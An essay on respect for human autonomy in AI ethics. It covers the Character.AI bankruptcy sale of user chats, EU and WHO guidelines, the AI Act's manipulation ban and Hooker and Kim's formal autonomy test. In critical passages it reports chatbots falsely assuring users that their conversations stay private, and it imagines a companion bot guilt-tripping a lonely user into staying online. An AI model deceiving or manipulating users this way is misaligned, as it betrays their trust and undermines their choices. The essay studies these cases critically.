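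On 14 November Character.AI named a preferred bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before. Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions asked the court to reject the deal. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that some of the chats discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The sale also included users' IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

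The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The policy did allow the company to pass on personal information if somebody bought the business, but it also included the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer.

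American bankruptcy law gives customers extra protection if a company's policy forbids the transfer of their data, so a company in trouble could weaken that protection by rewriting its policy before filing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) points out that Character.AI's policy contained no promise not to transfer data. The Trustee asked Character.AI to produce earlier versions of its policy and show how it had told users about the changes.

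Few users can have compared versions of the policy, but many must have read what the characters wrote. The Trustee reported that when users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot answered that it would share nothing "without your explicit permission". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a therapist character promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". A surgeon whose assistant told patients that an operation was harmless could not rely on a consent form that listed the risks on page nine. The company's own product misled users who believed these answers about what could happen to their chats.

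The company's best defence is based on the context of the transfer rather than on users' consent. When a dentist retires and sells the practice, the records go to the new dentist, as patients generally want. In its statement of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million and would keep the platform running, so that users could continue using their characters and chat histories without interruption.

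This would be a good answer if the buyer had to use the chats for that purpose only. A new dentist has the same professional duties as the old one, but the attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the chats (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). In the contract of 16 November, Character.AI made several promises about privacy and consent, but all of them would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made none about what it would do afterwards (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI now says in a press statement that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but this is a weak substitute for a contractual commitment.

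The contract also required a court order that would let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", who included the people who wrote the chats. DeGrazia and Millum say that researchers who want to reuse data should ask for participants' consent if they are easy to reach. Character.AI could ask most active users the next time they opened the app. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Smalley that users should at the very least have to opt in.

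Opting in would be harder for people who have stopped using the platform. It has far more American accounts than active users worldwide, so many accounts must be dormant, and their owners may never see a notice. The company could hold those accounts back, transfer each one if its owner returns and agrees, and delete the rest after a year. Some people would lose a character they were fond of, but that seems a smaller wrong than giving a stranger someone's conversations about suicide because that person did not check an old email address. This approach would also make the platform less valuable to a buyer and leave less money for creditors, but creditors have a claim to what the company owned, and how much of its users' private conversations it owned is in question.

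Under the terms it announced on 2 December, Character.AI will not transfer under-18s' accounts or the associated data to the buyer. This important concession meets part of the attorneys general's minimum demand, although a child who gave a false date of birth may still count as an adult.

However, the models are going to the buyer, and Character.AI says it trained them on users' conversations. Jones argues that deleting children's chats does not remove what the models learned from them, and the attorneys general asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale as well. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had gone further. In 2022 it ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy any models built on data they had collected from children under 13 through a weight-loss programme. That remedy is for data a company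 had no right to collect, and the parties still dispute whether Character.AI's data falls into that category. The company told its buyer that it had kept records of the source of each model's transferred training data and the consents that applied to it, so a court could examine this evidence before deciding.

On 18 November the Trustee appointed a privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, to advise the court, which is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Even if the judge required every user to opt in, some people mentioned in the chats would have no say, because users who confided in a therapist character presumably also wrote about parents, partners and friends who never had an account.

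## Whether the principle carries over from medicine to technology

Anyone who says that the sale of Character.AI users' chats disregards their autonomy assumes that the principle applies outside medicine, because Character.AI was not their doctor and never promised them a doctor's loyalty. Several committees have made the same assumption and adopted the principle for AI. Critics argue that the principle depends on institutions that only medicine has.

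### The case for carrying it over

The argument for judging language technology by the principle has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a claim to make certain decisions themselves, and nobody may obstruct, deceive or manipulate them in those decisions without a strong reason.
2. Language systems inform people who face such decisions, influence them, speak for them or use their words.
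3. Some person or organisation is answerable for each system.
4. Therefore, respect for autonomy is a suitable standard for judging these systems and the people responsible for them.

The first premise is not specific to doctors. When Mill called the individual sovereign, he was writing about society's power over its members. A stranger who tricks someone into refusing an operation wrongs them just as a surgeon who did the same would.

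However, some of a doctor's duties depend on being a doctor. Everyone must avoid deceiving others, but a train passenger who knows the risks of spinal surgery need not disclose them to the person in the next seat. Spence had to disclose them because his patient relied on him for advice. A company puts itself in a similar position when it offers a chatbot as a medical adviser, but not when it sells a spelling checker. The premise therefore rules out deception in any language system, but it requires disclosure only where people reasonably rely on the system to tell them what they need to know.

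The premise also covers only certain decisions. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that restricting someone's religion is serious, while making them stop at a red light hardly counts as a violation. A bad song recommendation is more like having to stop at a red light than like a restriction on religion.

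Designers can misjudge what matters to people. *Design for Human Autonomy* (Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) mentions devices that help disabled people live as much as possible like everyone else. Some of the intended users have developed their own ways of doing things and would rather have help with those.

Many examples support the second premise. A patient asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a drug, a campaign uses one to win votes, a surgeon learns through translation software that a patient agrees, and a developer trains a model on somebody's forum posts. These examples show that the principle is relevant, but not that the systems violate it. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, finds that AI can strengthen or weaken people's understanding, their competence and the voluntariness of their choices. For example, the same chatbot might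 improve a patient's understanding by explaining a consent form clearly and then weaken it by inventing a side effect.

The third premise is the weakest. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that large teams in several countries often build a system, that perhaps no one understands all of it, and that it is rarely possible to trace a fault to one person. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the model's developer can blame the company that adapted it, and that company can blame the user's wording.

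Medicine also had trouble assigning responsibility. Mary Schloendorff lost her case because New York's highest court did not hold hospitals responsible for their surgeons, a rule it abandoned only in 1957. Courts and legislators can likewise decide who is responsible for a chatbot without first finding an engineer to blame. They will find it harder to hold someone responsible who downloads a free model, alters it and runs it anonymously. In that case the premise describes what ought to be true, but an evaluator can still identify what is wrong with the system.

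### Developers are not doctors

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these resembled the four principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt doubts that such principles will work as well in AI, because of four differences between the fields:

- **Aims:** Doctors have a common aim, the patient's health, and a legal duty of loyalty to the patient. AI companies owe their main duties to shareholders, and what a company wants may be bad for the people its software affects.
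- **Traditions:** Doctors have argued for centuries about what makes a good doctor. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
- **Methods:** Hospitals have ethics committees, detailed codes and precedents for turning principles into decisions. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities.
- **Sanctions:** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. A programmer expelled from a professional society can go on programming.

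Mittelstadt thinks that general agreement on phrases such as "respect for autonomy" hides disagreements about what they require. An insurer, for example, may want a claims chatbot that discourages people from claiming. Its developers could sincerely endorse respect for autonomy and still disagree with claimants about whether the chatbot must mention the right to appeal.

The history of medicine suggests that loyalty matters less for autonomy than this comparison implies. For centuries, doctors had a common aim and a strong sense of duty, and they used both to justify hiding the truth. Mittelstadt notes that the American Medical Association's first code, of 1847, was paternalistic. Judges later imposed disclosure on doctors like Spence, who thought that staying silent was good medical practice. Deceiving someone can also wrong them when the deceiver has no special duty of loyalty to them.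 The Zurich researchers were not the Reddit users' doctors, but they still had no right to deceive them by inventing a trauma counsellor.

The same history supports Mittelstadt on another point, since doctors changed partly because outsiders could force them to. Voluntary codes seem to have little effect without enforcement. In a 2018 study that Mittelstadt cites, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional software developers. Telling some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest computing societies, made no observable difference to their answers. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) which found that a code reduces unethical behaviour only if an organisation makes the code part of its culture and enforces it.

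This is a good objection to trusting developers to apply the principle on their own, but not to using it to judge what they make. A speed limit is a reasonable standard on a road without police, even though some drivers will probably break it.

Mittelstadt proposes several remedies, including independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He argues it is odd that society licenses doctors but not the people who build software to do part of a doctor's work. A licence might help an engineer refuse an improper order. But managers usually decide whether a chatbot should keep people talking for as long as possible, so his proposal to examine companies and their business models, as well as individual conduct, seems more important.

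### Clocks, hearts and chatbots

Another objection is that a machine cannot respect anyone. Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, imagine a Sunday walker whose way is blocked by a pushy salesperson, a fallen tree or a broken delivery robot. All three obstruct the walker equally, but only the salesperson has a duty to let the walker pass. On this view, accusing a chatbot of disrespect makes as little sense as resenting the tree.

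Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that today's machines have no duties, but deny that machines are like trees. A clock ought to show the right time and a heart ought to pump blood, although neither has a duty to. They call such standards "ought-to-be norms", in contrast to the "ought-to-do norms" that apply to people.

One way to find the norms for a machine is to start with what a person in its position would owe to those affected. A person should not deceive customers, so a sales chatbot should be built not to mislead them. These norms create duties for people, just as clockmakers ought to make clocks that work and shops ought to warn customers about unreliable ones. Responsibility for an AI system therefore falls on its engineers, sellers, users and maintenance staff, and on legislators.

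The comparison with clocks is limited because the standard for judging a clock comes from its purpose. By that standard, a slot machine that keeps people gambling all night is a good machine. Laitinen and Sahlgren avoid this problem by starting from a machine's effects on people, which limit what it may do whatever its purpose.

These norms are useful alongside the duties of developers because they let an evaluator find a fault before anyone knows who caused it, just as an inspector can declare a bridge unsafe before finding out whether the builder was careless. This helps when a chatbot misleads people through errors nobody intended.

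The norms that Laitinen and Sahlgren list are mostly sensible. For example, if a system nudges people, its operators should be able to admit this openly when asked, and users should be able to accept it. However, they also hold that a system should discourage people from deferring to it. Gillon thinks that patients may leave a decision to their doctor, and someone who asks a chatbot to choose a restaurant does not need to be discouraged from relying on its choice. A better norm would require that a system not encourage more trust than its accuracy warrants.

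Even well-designed software may not give people everything they want from respect. A patient may care that the person explaining an operation sees them as entitled to refuse it, and current software can't offer that recognition. But it can give the patient accurate information and leave the decision to them, which is most of what the principle requires of a doctor.

### People who never used the system

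A doctor usually talks to the person being treated, but a language system often affects people other than its buyer or user. Hospitals buy translation software for their patients, and employers buy software that summarises job applications. Almost nobody could use a language system if respect for autonomy required the consent of everyone it affects.

Respect for autonomy does not give people the right to make every decision that affects them. If translation software garbles a patient's refusal of treatment, the patient loses control over their own body, even though the hospital is the software's user. A job applicant rejected by screening software may lose something just as important, but the applicant never had the right to decide whom to hire, just as demanding the next available organ does not entitle a transplant patient to it. The applicant can still object that the screening was unfair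 or careless, but these are complaints about justice and harm. If the software posed as a human recruiter to get the applicant to reveal more, it would also fail to respect the applicant's autonomy.

An evaluator should begin by asking whose decisions a system affects, rather than who uses it or pays for it. Some people with a claim to be considered will have no relationship with the company that built the system, such as a writer whose forum posts end up in its training data.

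### Signing for someone else's mistakes

Asking people for permission can be a way to avoid responsibility. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that consent does not excuse unreliable software. A hospital might hope that it does, because consent makes an operation acceptable that would otherwise be an assault.

A patient can choose whether to talk to an AI chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment. But when a hospital runs AI software on everyone's records to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually neither the patient nor the doctor can opt out of the warnings, and the patient has no way to judge whether they are reliable.

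In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of widely used sepsis software on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The software missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Getting each patient's signed consent would not have helped it find the cases it missed.

Spector-Bagdady and London conclude that hospitals must first establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair. Only then should they ask which uses depend on a patient's values, and seek consent for those. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen has suggested that a doctor's legal duty to tell patients about AI is probably strongest when the doctor has no good reason to believe its recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London reply that a patient's consent does not make it acceptable to use a tool the doctor thinks is faulty.

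Volunteers in drug trials agree to treatments that nobody has yet shown to work, but a committee reviews the risks before researchers ask anyone to join, and the researchers tell volunteers that the treatment is experimental. A hospital that tests unproven software on patients without these steps is presenting an experiment as ordinary care.

Hospitals can still tell patients about software they cannot refuse, because telling people something is different from asking their permission. A hospital can explain its sepsis alerts without pretending that patients have a choice.

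Many chatbots carry a short notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is useful, but it does not make users responsible for errors they have no practical way to detect. Someone who hears dozens of claims in one short conversation cannot check them all.

### What a community can decide

Another criticism is that consent treats people as isolated individuals. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They object that European guidelines treat trust as a property that engineers can build into a product and inspectors can certify. In their view, trust develops through a long relationship between developers and a community. They want developers to consult communities throughout a project, and they support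 Behrens's proposal to replace respect for autonomy with respect for persons.

Some decisions about language seem to belong to a group. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of recordings in Māori from volunteers, and it later turned down companies that wanted the data. Each volunteer could agree to make a recording but could not decide for all Māori speakers whether foreign companies should profit from their language.

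Consulting the community would add something that individual consent forms cannot, but it would not justify letting the community overrule its members about their own lives. If a woman wants to ask a chatbot about contraception and the elders of her community disapprove, a developer who follows the elders is helping them control her. Developers also have to decide who speaks for a community, and the people easiest to consult may be those who already have the most power in it. Amugongo and colleagues would at least have developers record whom they consulted and how they used the answers, so that anyone left out could object.

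### From bioethics to AI guidelines

The principle entered AI guidelines largely through *AI4People* (2018), a European proposal for AI policy by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues. They compared 47 principles from six existing sets and found that these largely fitted the four principles of bioethics. They added a fifth, "explicability", which means that people should be able to understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

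Floridi and colleagues write that in medicine people usually lose autonomy against their will, because they become unable to decide, whereas people hand decisions over to AI willingly. They therefore interpret autonomy differently from medical ethics, as the power to choose which decisions to delegate and to take them back later, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

This contrast is too sharp, since patients have always been able to leave decisions to their doctors. But the emphasis on taking decisions back is useful because it draws attention to the skills needed to do so. A pilot who has forgotten how to fly cannot land the plane after switching off the autopilot. Hofmann cites a study in which endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, became worse at finding growths without AI after getting used to working with it.

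The power to delegate is also not enough to protect a person's autonomy. Someone who can close a chatbot at any moment can still be deceived by it, and has no reason to close it until they notice the deception.

The European Commission's advisers soon adopted the same framework. In December 2018, the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which credited Beauchamp and Childress with the original four principles. The group reasoned that people have dignity, so they should be free to make choices about their own lives, and that this requires informed consent. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw. However, the group described informed consent as a decision about whether to "develop, use, or invest in" a system, which leaves out people who are subject to a system that someone else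 uses.

After receiving more than 500 comments, the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented the final version, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, on 8 April 2019. The group moved respect for human autonomy to first among four principles and dropped beneficence. In the paragraph on autonomy, it wrote that AI systems should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate people, and called for human oversight, but it no longer mentioned informed consent, opting out or withdrawal. The final wording is better on manipulation but less clear about who must ask whom for permission.

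Human oversight can also protect the wrong person's autonomy. Hofmann describes a town where people can get public benefits only through an AI scheduling system, on conditions they may find objectionable. If the town appointed an official to check and overrule the system, a human would be in control, but the claimants would have no more say than before. Floridi and colleagues raised a version of this problem when they asked whether "we" are the patient receiving AI or the doctor prescribing it. They answered that it depends on who "we" are, since a small group builds the systems that change everyone else's lives. In medical ethics, the decision belongs to a particular patient, but phrases such as "human control" do not specify whose control matters.

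The word "autonomy" causes further confusion because engineers also use it for machines. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Laitinen and Sahlgren call this functional autonomy, the ability to work without outside control, which bees and robot vacuum cleaners also have. The Montreal Declaration, one of the six sets of principles in *AI4People*, aims to promote the autonomy of people and control that of computers, but more autonomy for machines does not have to mean less for people. A dialysis machine that runs safely through the night without supervision gives its user more freedom. Restricting a machine's autonomy also does not guarantee that people's autonomy is respected, since a chatbot that follows a salesman's script word for word can still manipulate customers.

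The World Health Organization (WHO) put protecting autonomy first among six principles in its 2021 guidance on AI for health. It asked that people stay in control of health systems and medical decisions, and that the law protect patients' privacy and informed consent. Tiribelli (2023), in *The AI Ethics Principle of Autonomy in Health Recommender Systems*, objects that the EU and WHO texts mostly reduce autonomy to control over personal information. This is not quite fair to the WHO, whose guidance also covers control over medical decisions.

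Tiribelli's criticism is more convincing when applied to health apps. Their makers often assume that more personalised information makes people more autonomous. An app might tell an older man to eat five meals a day and walk 10,000 steps, and keep reminding him while he is fasting for Ramadan. Even if he has full control over his data, the advice doesn't take account of what he cares about. Some older people ignore such advice or fool the device. Tiribelli would have apps ask users about their values and adapt their advice to the answers. This seems right as long as users can decline to answer, since requiring them to disclose something like their religion would create a new privacy problem.

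### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU has turned part of the principle into law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines partly provide the sanctions Mittelstadt found missing in 2019, although the Act does not give developers the duty of loyalty that doctors owe their patients.

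The ban is much narrower than the moral principle. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely user that it will be heartbroken if he logs off, and he stays for another ten minutes. This resembles the doctor's sigh when a patient asked to leave, which DeGrazia and Millum count as manipulation. The chatbot's developer has probably done nothing illegal, because losing ten minutes is not a significant harm.

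Manipulation can also leave someone's ability to decide intact. Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock, cited by Van de Poel and colleagues, argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. The cancer patient who accepted chemotherapy to please a younger doctor may be an example, but his doctors still needed to justify what they did.

There are good reasons for the law to be narrower than the ethical principle. A government needs a stronger justification for fining a company than a critic needs for complaining about it, and officials could not investigate every attempt to make somebody feel guilty. But complying with Article 5 does not show that a chatbot respects people's autonomy.

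### Four stages of development

*Respect for Autonomy in the Machine Learning Pipeline* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and colleagues, 2023) criticises the guidelines from the EU's expert group for neither defining autonomy nor giving developers practical advice on respecting it. The paper divides the development of a machine-learning system, which learns patterns from data, into four stages. Its analysis covers systems that people use to make decisions.

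| Stage | Questions about autonomy | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which decisions will the system take over, and who can take them back? | A diagnostic tool gives a verdict without showing how uncertain it is |
| Data | Did people agree to this use of their data, and to how others describe them? | Strangers label people in photographs by sexual orientation |
| Model | Can the system decline to answer, and can people correct their data or leave? | The system guesses when a question is outside its scope |
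| Use | Do people know what the system is for, and could they manage without it? | Staff lose the skills they need to notice its errors |

The failure at the data stage happened in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train image-recognition software. Before 2020 its labels included people's presumed occupation, gender and sexual orientation, and nobody had asked the people in the pictures. When Kaiyu Yang and colleagues reviewed its 2,832 categories for people, they judged 1,593 to be offensive or sensitive. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues want those affected to have a say in such categories. This matters most for labels such as sexual orientation, where a person's own word should settle the matter, and much less for labels that presume little, such as "runner" for someone in running shoes.

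At the model stage, developers can let a system answer "I don't know" when its uncertainty passes a set threshold. Users can then look elsewhere, which they would have no reason to do if they saw a confident guess. Developers also have to balance giving people more of what they already chose against showing them something new. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues think that commercial pressure favours familiar options, so people may never learn about others they would have preferred.

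Some problems discussed as failures to respect autonomy are not mainly about autonomy. One example is software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime from the number of prior offences, which is not the same as the chance of reoffending. A bad prediction may mislead a judge and keep someone in prison, but prisoners do not decide the length of their own sentences. The prisoner's main complaint is injustice, and counting it as a failure to respect autonomy would make the principle too vague to guide anyone.

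Dividing the work into stages also makes it easier to find someone answerable. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model cannot change the model's training data, and Subías-Beltrán and colleagues warn that buyers of ready-made models lose control over many such choices. But the company still decides what to tell its users, when the chatbot should hand them over to a person, and whether to sell the product at all.

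## A logical version of the principle for testing a machine's rules

A developer can think carefully about every stage of a system's development and still not know whether a particular rule in its software respects autonomy. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University's business school proposed a test, written in the notation of logic, for individual rules. They wanted a test that did not depend on anyone's moral intuitions.

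### Action plans

The proposal in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) starts from the difference between acting and merely behaving. A hiccup is mere behavior because it has causes but no reason behind it. Someone who holds their breath to stop the hiccups is acting, and their reason is that they have heard it works and want to try it. The reason need not be good, but it must be coherent enough to explain what the person did.

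Because people act for reasons, Hooker and Kim write every decision as an action plan of the form "if these reasons hold, do this". For example, a pedestrian might plan to cross the street if she wants to catch a bus, the stop is on the other side and no cars are coming. Programmers often write a machine's instructions in the same form.

An action plan must give the person's real reasons, in their most general form. Suppose an ambulance driver with no patient on board turns on the siren to get through heavy traffic to a meeting with the boss. If the driver would also use the siren when late to collect the children from day care, the real reason is the importance of being on time. This requirement stops people from passing a moral test by describing their reasons too narrowly.

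One such test is Hooker and Kim's generalization principle, which resembles Kant's universal law. It requires that a person's reasons still make sense if everyone with the same reasons does the same thing. Ambulance drivers could probably get away with using the siren only to reach meetings with their bosses, but the city would crack down if they used it whenever they were in a hurry.

Hooker and Kim derive respect for autonomy from a similar idea. If certain reasons justify one person in blocking someone else's plan, the same reasons would justify others in blocking that person's plans. Anyone who violates autonomy therefore endorses the violation of their own, which Hooker and Kim regard as a contradiction. This inference seems hasty, since a footballer who shoots at goal can accept without contradiction that defenders may try to stop the shot. The test may still be useful, because people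 can agree, without accepting this proof, that it is usually wrong to block someone's plans.

### The formula

Let *a* be the person whose plan is being tested. For a machine's rules, this is the programmer, because Hooker and Kim do not think that current machines have duties of their own. Let *b* be someone else. The programmer plans to do A if C holds, and the other person plans to do B if D holds. The programmer's plan violates the other person's autonomy when:

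□P(C(a) ∧ D(b)) ∧ □(A(a) ↪ ¬B(b))

- C(a) and A(a) are the programmer's reasons and action, and D(b) and B(b) are the other person's.
- ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
- P means that whatever is in the brackets after it is physically possible.
- □ means that the programmer is rationally bound to believe what follows, so it would be irrational to deny it.
- A(a) ↪ ¬B(b) means that the programmer's action interferes with the other person's.

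In words, the programmer cannot reasonably deny that both sets of reasons could hold at the same time, or that the programmer's action would interfere with the other person's plans.

Hooker and Kim's full version, the joint autonomy principle, covers groups. It replaces D(b) with the reasons of everyone in the group and B(b) with all their actions. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) explains why this is necessary using the example of someone who throws a bomb into a crowd. The bomber may not know that the bomb will stop any particular person, but cannot deny that it will stop somebody.

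### Two ways to stop a pedestrian

Suppose the pedestrian steps into an empty street to catch her bus, and a bystander grabs her arm and pulls her back. The bystander's reasons are that the pedestrian wants to reach the bus stop, no cars are coming and she has started to cross. These reasons are consistent with her own reasons for crossing, and the pull interferes with her crossing, so the bystander violates her autonomy.

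Now suppose a car is coming. The bystander shouts, she does not hear, and the bystander pulls her out of the way. The pull is as forceful as before, but she never planned to walk in front of a car. One of the bystander's reasons is that a car is coming, while one of her own reasons is that no cars are coming. The two sets of reasons cannot both be true, so the first half of the formula is false and the bystander has not violated her autonomy.

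Mill reached the same conclusion in *On Liberty* about a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, others may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river.

### A patient who refuses her medicine

A machine that reminds patients to take their medicine may have to decide whether to tell a supervisor when a patient refuses. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson programmed a robot to make this decision. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) explains that a doctor first enters how much harm or lost benefit a missed dose could cause, and how soon. The robot e-mails the supervisor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The Andersons think reporting a refusal too soon would violate the patient's autonomy.

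Hooker and Kim discuss a case in which the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable. They use these scores to illustrate the Andersons' method:

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Ethicists tell the Andersons which option is right, in this case "Don't notify", and a program looks for a general principle that fits those answers. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a later version of the program, which subtracts one option's scores from the other's, so "Don't notify" is 2 points worse at doing good and 4 points better at respecting autonomy. It then searches for minimum differences that separate right answers from wrong ones. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicists give opposite answers, the ethicists must identify another relevant feature or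 use a wider range of scores.

Hooker and Kim object that this method makes autonomy too easy to outweigh. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison for fraud, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If ten thousand people each gain one point of benefit, the violation of the manager's autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to outweigh this. If only one person gained, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would benefit from violating it.

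This objection wrongly assumes that the program adds up the scores. The ethicists' examples could lead the program to a rule that always favours the option that respects autonomy more by a certain amount, however much benefit is lost. The manager would then be safe without a score of −10,001, but only because the ethicists had supplied the right examples. Hooker and Kim cite evidence that professional ethicists' intuitions are not much better than other people's.

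Under Hooker and Kim's formula, the number of people who benefit does not matter. Prison would interfere with almost everything the manager plans to do, so the company violates her autonomy whether it enriches one shareholder or ten thousand. The drawback is that they never allow a violation of autonomy for the sake of a greater good, whereas most bioethicists treat such a violation as a pro tanto wrong, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh.

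The principle makes an exception for coercion that prevents only unethical behaviour. In an example from Hooker and Kim, a robot may grab its owner's arm to stop a theft, but it may not lock the owner in a closet to prevent tax fraud, because this would also prevent many innocent actions. This standard makes it hard to justify isolating a patient with tuberculosis, because isolation would also prevent harmless actions the patient may have planned, such as a walk alone in the woods.

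Hooker and Kim also disagree with the Andersons about the patient. She may not want the supervisor to know that she refused the medicine, but they write that her desire for secrecy "is not an action plan, ethical or otherwise". The machine does not force her to take the medicine or stop her from doing anything else, so notifying the supervisor does not violate her autonomy.

Hooker and Kim's principles seem to require the machine to notify the supervisor, not just permit it. Their third principle requires people to choose, among the options that pass the other two tests, the one they can rationally believe will produce the most good, and Hooker and Kim assume that notifying the supervisor does more good. Her objection, which was decisive for the Andersons, does not count here as an objection from autonomy.

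### Agreeing in advance

The result changes if notification affects what the patient can do. In Hooker and Kim's 2019 version, she will become disoriented without the medicine, and the staff keep disoriented patients indoors because of the busy streets outside. She plans to go out anyway and may have a coherent reason for taking the risk. If the machine tells the staff, they will stop her, so a rule of reporting every refusal violates her autonomy.

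Hooker and Kim would change the rule so that the machine reports a refusal only if the patient agreed to such reports when she entered the home. The table applies their formula to two plans that a patient who knows the policy might have:

| Patient's plan | Report every refusal | Report only patients who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Go out after taking the medicine | No violation | No violation |
| Go out after refusing it, having never agreed to reports | Violation | No violation |

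Under the revised rule, the machine reports a patient only if she has refused the medicine and agreed to reports. The first plan applies only if she has taken the medicine, and the second only if she has not agreed to reports, so neither can conflict with the rule. A patient who agrees in effect adds an exception to her own plans.

As with any informed consent, Hooker and Kim require that she understand the policy and be free to refuse it. She may not be free to refuse if every home nearby has the same policy.

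The formula does not deal well with patients who change their minds. Once a patient has agreed, it will always be true that she agreed, even if she later tells the staff she takes it back. A programmer could limit the rule to patients who have agreed and not withdrawn, as medical ethics would normally require. But then a patient could withdraw just as the machine was about to send its report, which would defeat the purpose of asking her in advance.

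### A chatbot that reports its users

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about their heavy drinking, and the company has programmed it to send such conversations to the user's employer. On Hooker and Kim's account, the company violates the user's autonomy if the user was planning to go to work on Monday and the employer is certain to suspend them, but not if the user merely wants the employer not to know.

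The verdict is less clear if the employer will only *probably* suspend the user. Kim and colleagues discuss a driver who brakes hard to avoid hitting a pedestrian while another car follows closely behind. They conclude that braking does not violate the second driver's autonomy, because the first driver can rationally believe that a crash is avoidable, even if one is likely. By the same reasoning, the company could send the conversation to an employer who suspends nine out of ten such users. Their principle of doing the most good might rule this out, but the autonomy principle would not.

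Hooker and Kim are right that wanting something does not oblige others to provide it. A patient who demands the next available organ, for example, is not thereby owed it. The chatbot's user has a stronger claim, because people should normally be able to decide who learns what they say in confidence. But in Hooker and Kim's logic, consent only changes a person's plans and does not give permission, so if the user has no relevant plan, the company does not need to ask. A harmless experiment on an anaesthetised patient could pass the test for the same reason.

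The user may also have had a plan that the formula cannot protect, such as "if nobody else will read this, I will write about my drinking". The company's rule makes the condition false, so the company's reasons and the user's cannot both hold, and there is no violation. Yet the user has described their drinking to their employer, which they never planned to do. The formula can detect a rule that blocks people's plans, but not one that leads people to act on their plans in the wrong circumstances.

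Hooker and Kim could still condemn the company by their generalization principle, which they say also governs the release of online data to marketing firms. If every chatbot reported its users to their employers, people would presumably stop confiding in chatbots, and there would be nothing left to report. This is a good argument against the rule, but it doesn't address the user's main complaint, which is losing their say over a private conversation. The argument would also fail if people were careless enough to keep confiding.

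The autonomy principle lets the company's rule pass, which is therefore a fault, at least if a programmer uses the principle as a complete test of respect for autonomy. It is better to use the principle only to check for obstruction, and to require permission separately before a machine shares what someone told it in confidence.

### Interference and descriptions

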